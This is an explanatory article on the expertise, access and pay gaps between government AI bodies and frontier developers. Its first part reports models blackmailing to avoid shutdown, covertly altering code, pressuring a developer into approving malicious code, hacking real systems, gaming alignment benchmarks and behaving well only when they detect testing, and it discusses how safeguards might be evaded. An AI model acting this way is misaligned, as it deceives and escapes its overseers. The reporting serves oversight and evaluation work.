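# The technical expertise gap between AI regulators and frontier developers

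## What judging frontier alignment work requires

The technical expertise gap between AI regulators and frontier developers is the difference between what government and company staff can work out from the same evidence about an AI model. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, the British and American governments and the European Union have each set up a body to examine how safely these companies build their systems, but most of the people who could do this well are employed by the companies.

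Much of the work to be examined is alignment work, which is research and engineering meant to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and to test whether it does. Alignment work includes training a model to refuse to help with fraud and building a simulated office to see whether the model commits fraud when it has the chance. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, a group with members from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a typical set of evaluations. They placed models as autonomous agents in invented high-stakes situations and found cases in which the agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. In earlier experiments of the same kind, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Deciding what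 transcripts of such tests imply about a product in public use takes skills that governments find hard to hire.

### Expertise, access and authority

Complaints that governments cannot keep up with AI companies often run together three different problems.

The expertise gap is a difference in how well regulators and developers can interpret the same evidence. For example, a developer might send a ministry a table showing that its newest model scores close to full marks on every test of research ability. An official may take the table for a thorough measurement, but a specialist would see that the tests are "saturated", meaning that the model scores too close to the maximum for them to show how much more it could do.

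The access gap is the difference in which models, training records and internal test results regulators and developers may see. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety reports, saw a great deal inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A government scientist who reads the published text, however skilled, gets the conclusions but only part of the reasons.

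The authority gap is the lack of legal power to act on a technical finding. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute had the access and expertise to discover this but no power to order a remedy.

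Hiring experts narrows the expertise gap but does not directly narrow the gaps in information and legal authority, which require disclosure rules and statutes. The three gaps still interact, because an agency without experts would hardly know which records to demand or what to order once it had them.

### The three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its listed tasks include evaluating AI risks to national security and public safety, researching safeguards and alignment, and informing policymakers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models and works on standards. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed again in autumn 2026, as CAISSI. The EU AI Office is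 the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Of the three, only the AI Office can impose penalties. Its fines on providers of these models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI and CAISI depend on persuasion and developers' willingness to cooperate.

### How a reviewer examines a safety claim

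A developer that calls a model safe usually means only that a certain kind of catastrophe is unlikely, given certain tests and safeguards. A competent reviewer first checks whether those tests measure the property the developer claims.

Capability tests often show only part of what a model can do. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set the bound. It instead judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Its results also fitted the trend of earlier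 models, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. METR's judgment may well be right, but it is an expert's estimate, and a reader who took the 38 tasks as a measured ceiling would have misunderstood it. The full title of a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

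Developers face the same difficulty. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests, so the company based its finding about the model's research ability mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In the review's summary, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Arithmetic supports the objection to sample size. If all 16 had answered "no", and if they were a random draw from the research staff, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share of research staff who would answer "yes" would still be about 17 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17).

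A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model can pass every alignment test and still misbehave in real use. To check for this, a reviewer looks for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, varies how realistic the scenario is, and compares test results with the model's behaviour in real use. Evaluation awareness was METR's main point of disagreement when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR knew of some misaligned behaviour, none of it severe, that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, so the assessment could have missed other similar cases.

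A reviewer also has to check what a report leaves out. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the February survey as a "no", a small error that nobody could have caught from the summary alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a larger omission. The company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case of similar or worse severity. A reviewer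 would still want to know how often each stage misses a true case, particularly since a Claude model carried out the second.

In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude may have believed the instructions, or it may have been disposed to carry on even if it knew the systems were real. Anthropic favoured the first explanation in a letter to Congress, which blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms that includes the episode. To decide between the two explanations, a reviewer would search the transcripts for moments when Claude encountered signs of a real system and check what it did next.

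AISI and Anthropic have had a similar dispute over the Mythos 5 tests. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested and saw newer models behave better, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about the cause, which could be improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Either would fit the scores, so the scores alone can't establish whether the newer models are safer or only better at passing the tests.

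### METR's October 2026 review

METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, involved all of these steps. It examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August and covered models up to mid-July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system labelled Model 2. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low" from "very low", and it defended the new rating with eight claims.

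One claim, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed. Three are about disposition. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour without anyone knowing, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts would also do little expected harm. Two more are about safeguards such as monitoring, which Anthropic thinks are likely to stop a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment but only "somewhat likely" to stop one from pervasive misalignment. The last two are that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment into a model is low.

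Anthropic gives four lines of support for the claim about pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Whether "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" combine to make "very unlikely" depends on whether the lines can fail independently. If three checks each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a real problem and their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. If a shared flaw makes them fail together, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Evaluation awareness could be such a flaw, since it would distort tests on both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its argument.

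Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They had begun before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not alter any conclusions. METR has had more material for other assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026, it received the passages cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For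 METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

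This preference for capability evidence makes sense given what outsiders can check. METR had seen Mythos 5 struggle with METR's own tasks, and users also notice a model's weaknesses. Good alignment training is much harder to confirm, because the evidence comes largely from tests that the model may recognise. Outsiders' knowledge of safeguards is mostly limited to what the developer chooses to describe. Limited capabilities had already been part of METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic in the 2025 pilot. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

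However, a verdict that rests on a model's limited capability may not hold for the next model, whereas effective monitoring would still protect people when a stronger model arrived. The evidence of limited capability is also weaker than one would like, because METR had failed to find an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities four months earlier.

The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their overall conclusion did not change, but it now depended less on the safeguards and more on limited capability. A government analyst with the same training but only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring, and more expertise would not have corrected that error. But an official who saw the examples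 without knowing how such monitoring works might not have noticed that they mattered.

### The skills involved and who has them

A reviewer needs experience training large models to judge Anthropic's claim that its training process was unlikely to produce hidden misalignment. Someone with that experience knows how models learn to score well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises this concern about alignment itself, since companies report scores on alignment benchmarks but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Cotra works on METR's investigations and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

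Evaluation design is a separate skill, because the model being tested may be more capable than the evaluator and may have already seen the test. Reviewers also need security expertise. Anthropic's safeguards include monitoring after the fact, sandboxes (closed computing environments), human review of code changes, and classifiers that block dangerous actions, and a reviewer must think about how a capable model would get around each of them. Statistics is the easiest skill for governments to find, since it is common in health and economic agencies. A statistician could have questioned the survey of 16, but could hardly have judged what the answers implied about a language model.

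Few people outside the developers combine these skills, largely because they lack access to frontier work, not because they lack talent. A frontier training run costs far more than a university department can spend, so people learn how one goes wrong by working at one of a handful of companies. Those companies treat the details as trade secrets, as Anthropic's redactions show. Cotra reports that even researchers at rival developers depend on each other's public papers, system cards (the documents that accompany a new model) and risk reports, which seldom contain enough detail; scientists outside the industry face a "massive information asymmetry". Knowledge of frontier models also goes out of date quickly. An evaluation that separated strong models from weak ones a year ago may now be too easy to tell them apart, and a specialist who has spent that year away from current models has to catch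 up. AISI tells applicants that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that it has had to recruit from the developers.

### Disagreement among experts

Expertise of this sort reduces uncertainty about a model but does not remove it. The clearest evidence comes from the assessment in which METR had high access to Anthropic's data. Much of the material that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR wrote that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The remaining dispute over that threshold was much narrower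 than one over whether the models were safe, but it is still the part that matters to a regulator deciding whether extra precautions are due.

Views about future systems diverge much further. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about later ones. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long critical of the industry, that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. These people read much the same published research but disagree about how far evidence from present models applies to much more capable ones, and no available evaluation settles that. Mowshowitz makes a related point, that a reader's opinion of Anthropic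 depends on whether alignment is the kind of problem its methods can solve.

Cotra attributes part of the problem to the immaturity of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and the companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. On this view, outside investigators should spend less effort auditing claims and more producing evidence, and publish it so that others can check their interpretation. A government therefore needs people who can do original research on these models as well as people who can check a document against a standard. It also needs several of them, because an agency that relies on one or two experts gains their skill but also adopts their assumptions about how hard alignment is.

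## Pay in government and at frontier developers

To hire several people who can do original research on frontier models, an agency has to recruit from the same small pool as OpenAI and Anthropic. In San Francisco, developers typically advertise salaries for alignment researchers that are roughly twice the maximum at AISI or on the standard US federal scale. Developers also offer shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

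### AISI: base salary plus allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff an ordinary civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance is paid with the salary and staff may spend it as they like. The scale below comes from *Misuse Red Team*, AISI's September 2026 advert for researchers who attack the safeguards of frontier models to find weaknesses. AISI pays an employer pension contribution of 28.97 per cent on the base salary alone, and the last column gives the resulting sum.

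| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

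Most AISI offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI bases its pension contribution on base salary alone, which stops rising at Level 6, so promotion to Level 7 brings a larger allowance but no extra pension. If the contribution were based on the whole £145,000, it would be worth about £42,000 a year, nearly double what AISI pays.

AISI uses the same scale for some staff who don't do research themselves, including a manager it sought for its cyber research programmes in August 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*). Both jobs sit outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists, so AISI already has considerable freedom over pay. But other parts of the British government will pay more than AISI's top level for AI skills. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office was offering up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use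 of AI across departments (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026).

### CAISI: the federal ceiling and the ways round it

The starting point for pay at CAISI is the General Schedule (GS), the standard pay scale for white-collar federal staff. It has 15 grades of ten steps each, plus a supplement for local labour costs, which is 33.94 per cent around Washington. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, a GS-15 employee in Washington starts at $169,279 and earns $191,850 at step 5. Steps 6 to 10 all pay $197,200, because the law caps GS salaries at the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior appointees.

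The ceiling on General Schedule pay was $195,200 in 2025. Without it, a GS-15 at step 10 would now earn about $220,000. My Federal Retirement, a website for federal employees, projects that base rates and local supplements will stay at their 2026 levels in 2027.

Several legal authorities allow pay above the GS-15 cap. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI's scientists and engineers will need pay at or above the GS-15 level, and that senior researchers and team leads will need more than the cap. IFP says the government could offer higher pay through the ST and SL categories, which are for senior scientists and specialists, or through the "excepted service", which covers appointments outside the normal competitive process.

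A third route belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. Under the statute reproduced in govinfo's *Hiring critical technical experts*, the Secretary of Commerce may appoint scientific and engineering staff regardless of the usual rules on classification and pay, up to a maximum rate that federal law ties to the Vice President's salary. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §275*, the power covers at most 15 people and expires on 9 August 2027, unless Congress renews it. Those 15 places are for the whole of NIST, which also has laboratories working on everything from atomic clocks to building materials.

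Two bills would help. A House bill would allow the centre itself up to 15 technical experts paid at high executive rates, according to PolicyRisk. A Senate bill would extend NIST's existing authority through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Neither would bring federal pay close to a developer's. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, puts the top of the federal scales at around $250,000, which is about where OpenAI's lowest advertised range for alignment researchers begins.

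### The EU AI Office: contract grades, allowances and tax

The AI Office recruits most of its new specialists as contract agents, who are temporary staff on the EU's pay scale. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 enforcement jobs in 2027, subject to the budget. Technology specialists enter Function Group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract agents. A first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six, so a researcher who leaves a permanent job for Brussels gives up job security, which the salary does not reflect.

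The EU AI Office's advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Allowances and tax treatment make these salaries worth more than they look. Staff who move to Belgium from abroad can usually claim an expatriation allowance of 16 per cent of basic salary, and staff can also receive household and child allowances. They pay a progressive EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and it is usually much lower than Belgian income tax would be.

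A British employee on £130,000 keeps about £81,000 after income tax and national insurance, or $109,000 at $1.35 to the pound. A foreign recruit at the top of the Brussels range, with the expatriation allowance, could take home about the same. Tax barely changes the comparison with San Francisco. Even if an EU employee paid no tax on $120,000 and a developer's employee lost 45 per cent of a $425,000 salary, the developer's employee would still take home almost twice as much.

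### What developers pay

Developers' job adverts are the best guide to what an ordinary recruit can expect to earn. Anthropic advertises a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. OpenAI offers $380,000 to $500,000 for a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. It has also advertised an alignment research job at $295,000 to $500,000 and a job monitoring models' written reasoning at $250,000 to $445,000. All four jobs also come with equity.

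Applicants for the agent safety job need no earlier experience in safety or alignment, according to the advert. A developer willing to train newcomers competes with governments for strong machine learning engineers in general, so a government agency can't escape the competition by recruiting outside the small community of alignment researchers.

The pay gap is smaller for AISI researchers who stay in Britain than for those who move to San Francisco. Anthropic has advertised a research job at £250,000 to £270,000, about twice the salary at AISI's Level 6.

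Equity is harder to value. Developers mainly grant it as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise price", so it pays off only if the share is worth more than that. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually a period of service. Employees earn both gradually, which is called vesting, and normally lose the unvested part if they leave.

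When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held equity worth about $44 million each on average (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). At least 400 early hires stood to have $100 million or more. The average is the value of 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion stock units divided by the headcount, before tax and the cost of exercising the options, and it does not describe any individual employee's holding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*). The stock units had also not met their service condition at the time.

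The average exercise price was $2.91, so a typical option was worth about $80 at the listing price. Nobody joining in 2026 can expect a similar gain, because new recruits receive equity at close to its current market value and benefit only from any later growth.

The company's yearly spending on staff is a better guide to what new employees receive. Anthropic's average compensation cost was $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Equity made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion, according to a Business Insider report relayed in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). Across 5,300 people, the annual average is about $830,000 in equity and $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax. The $450,000 fits the advertised salaries well. The equity average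 includes executives and star recruits, so the median is probably a good deal lower.

Before a company lists its shares, staff can usually sell theirs only when the company arranges it. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that such sales had brought OpenAI and Anthropic employees $14 billion by June 2026. Fore reports that Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of listing, and a further 35 per cent after the company's 2026 earnings. Equity at the leading developers is therefore close to cash, though its price can fall before employees can sell.

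The offers of $100 million or more that made headlines in 2025 went to a handful of people as a few companies competed for them, so they are a poor guide to what a typical alignment researcher gives up by joining a regulator. Kabir mentions one researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. Packages worth seven figures a year are less unusual, since Anthropic's average cost per employee is already that high.

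### The same researcher over four years

Suppose a mid-career researcher with some frontier experience can choose between all four employers and stays for four years. The assumptions lean towards the public bodies. AISI hires the researcher in the middle of Level 6, CAISI pays the GS ceiling, and the AI Office pays the top of its 2025 range and renews the contract each year. Anthropic pays the midpoint of its San Francisco range. The researcher gets no rise at any of them, and all figures are before tax.

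| Employer | Salary | Employer pension contributions | Equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | $702,000 | $117,000 | none | $819,000 |
| CAISI | $789,000 | $39,000 | none | $828,000 |
| EU AI Office | $480,000 | $96,000 | none | $576,000 |
| Anthropic | $1,700,000 | $40,000 | $1,600,000 | $3,340,000 |

In the pension column, the American figure is the government's contribution of up to 5 per cent to a personal savings plan. It leaves out the traditional federal pension, because employees must serve five years to qualify and this researcher leaves after four. The EU figure is based on an assumed employer's share of a fifth of salary, and the Anthropic figure on an assumed $10,000 a year. The AISI contribution goes into a scheme that normally pays a guaranteed pension, so it is only a rough measure of what the employee gets.

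The equity figure assumes a constant share price and $400,000 of equity a year, about half of Anthropic's average cost per head. If the price halved on the first day and stayed there, the total would be $2.54 million. If the shares became worthless, the researcher would still earn $1.74 million, slightly more than twice as much as at AISI or CAISI and three times as much as at the AI Office. If the advertised AI Office salary excludes the expatriation allowance, the total there could be up to $77,000 higher.

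A developer pays about twice as much in salary as the two better-paying public bodies, and four times as much when equity is included at an unchanged price. Living costs in San Francisco offset some of this difference, but not $2.5 million.

### Which staff an agency loses

A pay difference of this size could leave an agency with fewer staff, or with the same number of less skilled ones. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models the second possibility in banking. In the model, people of differing ability choose between working for a bank and working for its regulator, and regulators get something from the job besides pay, such as a sense of public service or useful experience. Bankers are more skilled than regulators on average, and their pay depends more on performance. The model also predicts that when finance booms, banks draw away the best regulators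 and misbehaviour increases.

A simplified version shows why the best leave first. Say that an agency pays everyone the same salary *s*, that each worker values public service at *m* a year, and that a developer pays *p* for each unit of ability *a*. A worker prefers the agency when

*s* + *m* > *p* × *a*,

which means that everyone with ability below (*s* + *m*)/*p* chooses the agency. With a salary of $200,000, a public-service value of $100,000 and a developer's rate of $200,000, the cut-off is 1.5. If a boom lifts the developer's rate to $300,000, the cut-off drops to 1.0, and the agency loses everyone between 1.0 and 1.5, who were its best people. To win them back through pay alone, it would have to raise its flat salary to $350,000.

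In the sketch, the GS ceiling gives a very good researcher at step 10 the same salary as an average one at step 6, whereas a developer can pay the better researcher several times as much. AISI's allowance partly addresses this by letting pay vary more by technical level, but the allowance stops at Level 7.

In an extension of Bond and Glode's model, young regulators build skills on the job and the best of them move to banks in mid-career. An AI agency offers similar training, since its staff test several developers' models before release. It may therefore recruit talented juniors fairly easily and still be short of senior people.

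The banking model overstates what society loses when an alignment researcher leaves government for a developer. A skilled examiner who joins a bank stops examining and may help the bank avoid scrutiny, whereas the researcher may go on making the developer's models safer. The government loses the ability to check that work, but society doesn't lose all the benefit of the researcher's skill.

*Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) found that until 1990, finance workers earned about the same as workers with similar education in other industries. By 2006 they earned 50 per cent more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250 per cent more than those in other industries. A 2009 version of the paper argued that regulators could not compete with these wages and so lacked staff able to understand the industry they oversaw.

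These figures compare finance with other industries rather than directly with regulators, so they aren't strictly comparable with the four-year table. Still, the gap for AI researchers looks considerably larger than the average gap that worried Philippon and Reshef. They also found that greater earnings risk could explain about half of the rise in finance's average premium. Some of a developer's premium similarly compensates for risk, because its share price can collapse, while government salaries rarely do. But in the four-year comparison, the developer pays twice as much even if its shares become worthless.

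### How US financial regulators left the standard scale

Congress dealt with this problem at the bank regulators in 1989, when it passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act after hundreds of savings and loan associations had collapsed. The act let the main federal bank regulators, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, set their own pay outside the General Schedule. It also required them to seek comparable pay with one another so that they would not poach each other's examiners. Most could afford this because their funding came from industry fees and assessments rather than annual appropriations.

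The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, stayed on the standard scale. About a third of its employees left between 1998 and 2000, during the technology boom, according to the Government Accountability Office. In January 2002 Congress gave the SEC authority to match the bank regulators' pay, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission got similar powers later that year. The exempt agencies' scales now extend well beyond the GS ceiling.

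Turnover at the SEC fell after the change. It is hard to say how much pay contributed, because the technology boom had just ended and Wall Street was hiring fewer people. Better pay did not guarantee better supervision. SEC staff examined Bernard Madoff's firm in the mid-2000s and missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history, and the agency's inspector general later blamed inexperienced examiners, among other failings. The Office of Thrift Supervision had been free to set its own pay since 1989, and it supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the biggest bank failure in American history.

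The precedent shows that Congress can exempt a whole agency from the standard pay scale when it accepts that the scale is unworkable. The bills for CAISI are much narrower. An exemption for 15 people would cover a few team leads and leave the researchers who run the tests on the standard scale.

### People who took the pay cut

Some experts join government anyway. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist in April 2024. *Why I joined AISI* gives Irving's two main reasons. The first is that safety was progressing too slowly relative to AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate on safer choices. The second is that Irving expected to have much more influence at AISI than on a developer's safety team, because so few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the people Irving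 consulted thought AISI was the better choice.

Irving had another, more personal reason. Safety work inside a developer also speeds up AI progress in general. Irving thought the arguments for doing it were often correct but "uneasy to live in day to day", a discomfort that a developer can't easily remove with money.

The essay is also a recruitment piece on AISI's website. It ends by inviting researchers to apply and doesn't mention pay. It is good evidence that a leading researcher can prefer government for coherent reasons, but not of how many others would. AISI's careers page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, so both have left those roles despite strong motives for joining.

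AISI can offer some things that are scarce in industry. In its adverts, it promises early access to several companies' models, freedom to pursue research without product pressure, and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. A researcher at OpenAI will not usually get to test an unreleased Anthropic model. But developers can often offer a sense of mission too, so they have an *m* of their own in the equation above. Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, according to Fore, and OpenAI asks for people motivated by safety in its agent safety advert.

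The new wealth at Anthropic could make its employees more or less likely to move to government. An employee who already has $20 million may feel free to take a government salary, and a few probably will. But employees with large unvested grants lose them by leaving, and the shares they keep create legal conflicts of interest if they join a regulator.

### Is pay the main barrier?

Many people close to the problem think pay matters a great deal. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but were not competitive for AI expertise. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that pay scales left little flexibility to attract people from the private sector. AISI, by contrast, has been able to pay more than typical civil service rates.

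AISI's faster growth seems to support this. It had about 90 technical staff by August 2025, and at least two people moved there from the AI Office that year. But AISI could also hire nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, while the AI Office required EU citizenship, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it was free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, described applicants to the AI Office who took other jobs during the months of waiting. The AI Office lost these people because of the delay, not the salary. Mahmood likewise names slow hiring and divestment rules, along with pay caps, as reasons the US government struggles to compete.

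Government agencies are sometimes not hiring. On a careers page updated on 30 September, NIST (2026) said that CAISI's Frontier Assessment and Partnerships teams were "not hiring at this time". AISI's careers page has also shown no open technical roles. Raising salaries won't help an agency recruit researchers while it has no vacancies, though it may help keep existing staff.

Pay is probably not the main barrier to hiring capable people in general. Governments have attracted good researchers at half a developer's salary, and citizenship rules, delays and a lack of vacancies have each kept out people who might have accepted an offer. Pay probably is the main barrier for senior researchers with recent experience of training frontier models, because they have the most equity to lose. They are also the people best able to judge a developer's claims about its training process. Records of how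 many candidates refuse government offers, and why, would test this much better than salary tables.

Closing the salary gap would not cost much by government standards. Paying 50 researchers $425,000 each, instead of $197,200, would add about $11.4 million a year. That increase would take up most of the $15 million operating budget that IFP attributes to CAISI, so it would require new money from Congress as well as a higher legal limit on pay. It would still match only the salary, since a government has no shares to offer.

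## Recruitment rules, nationality and security clearance

A researcher who would accept a government salary still has to get through the government's hiring process. People at the top of the field expect to go from application to first day in about one week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service. That figure seems too short, since few people can leave a job that fast, and it may be closer to the time developers take to make a firm offer. Under American and European government procedures, even a firm offer takes months, and nationality rules exclude many researchers before they can apply.

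### AISI: an exception to open competition

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. A department normally advertises the job, assesses all applicants against the same criteria and offers it to the best one. The rule stops ministers and managers from giving jobs to their friends, but it also means that a manager who has found the right researcher can't hire that person without a competition.

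Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them or when the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. AISI approached the Commission in 2024, and its parent department argued that AISI had to start work quickly and that the rest of government did not have the specialised skills it needed.

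The Commission normally has to approve each exception to open competition at Pay Band 2 or above, the level of a director in the senior civil service. For AISI it piloted "Class Approvals", each of which covers several exceptional appointments of a defined type and can be granted before the department knows whom it will hire. AISI could therefore hire senior staff without an open competition or a separate request for each person.

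The approvals covered only certain types of role, and AISI still had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews. It also had to report its appointments to the Civil Service Commission, which publishes the senior ones by name. The pilot began with a few recruits. As AISI improved its processes and reporting, the Commission allowed the department more exceptions and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

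The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments made by this route from April to September 2025. Fifteen were at AISI, including its head of alignment, its head of testing and several engineers. The other 18 were all secondments (temporary loans of staff), and 12 of those were lawyers lent to the competition regulator. AISI was the only body on the list that used these approvals to recruit its own staff. The list covers only senior appointments, but it includes the engineers because the Commission judges seniority by salary as well as grade. The true number of AISI exceptions is probably higher because the list omits more junior recruits.

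Exceptions of all kinds are fairly common. The Commission considered 442 between January and November 2025, slightly fewer than in the same months of 2024 (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*).

A candidate for a technical job at AISI sends a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills assessments, and has two to four interviews, one of them with AISI's leadership. At two stages a week, this would take about two to three weeks. Vetting and a notice period could then add a month or more. AISI has therefore probably removed the slowest parts of civil service recruitment but still not matched the one-week norm.

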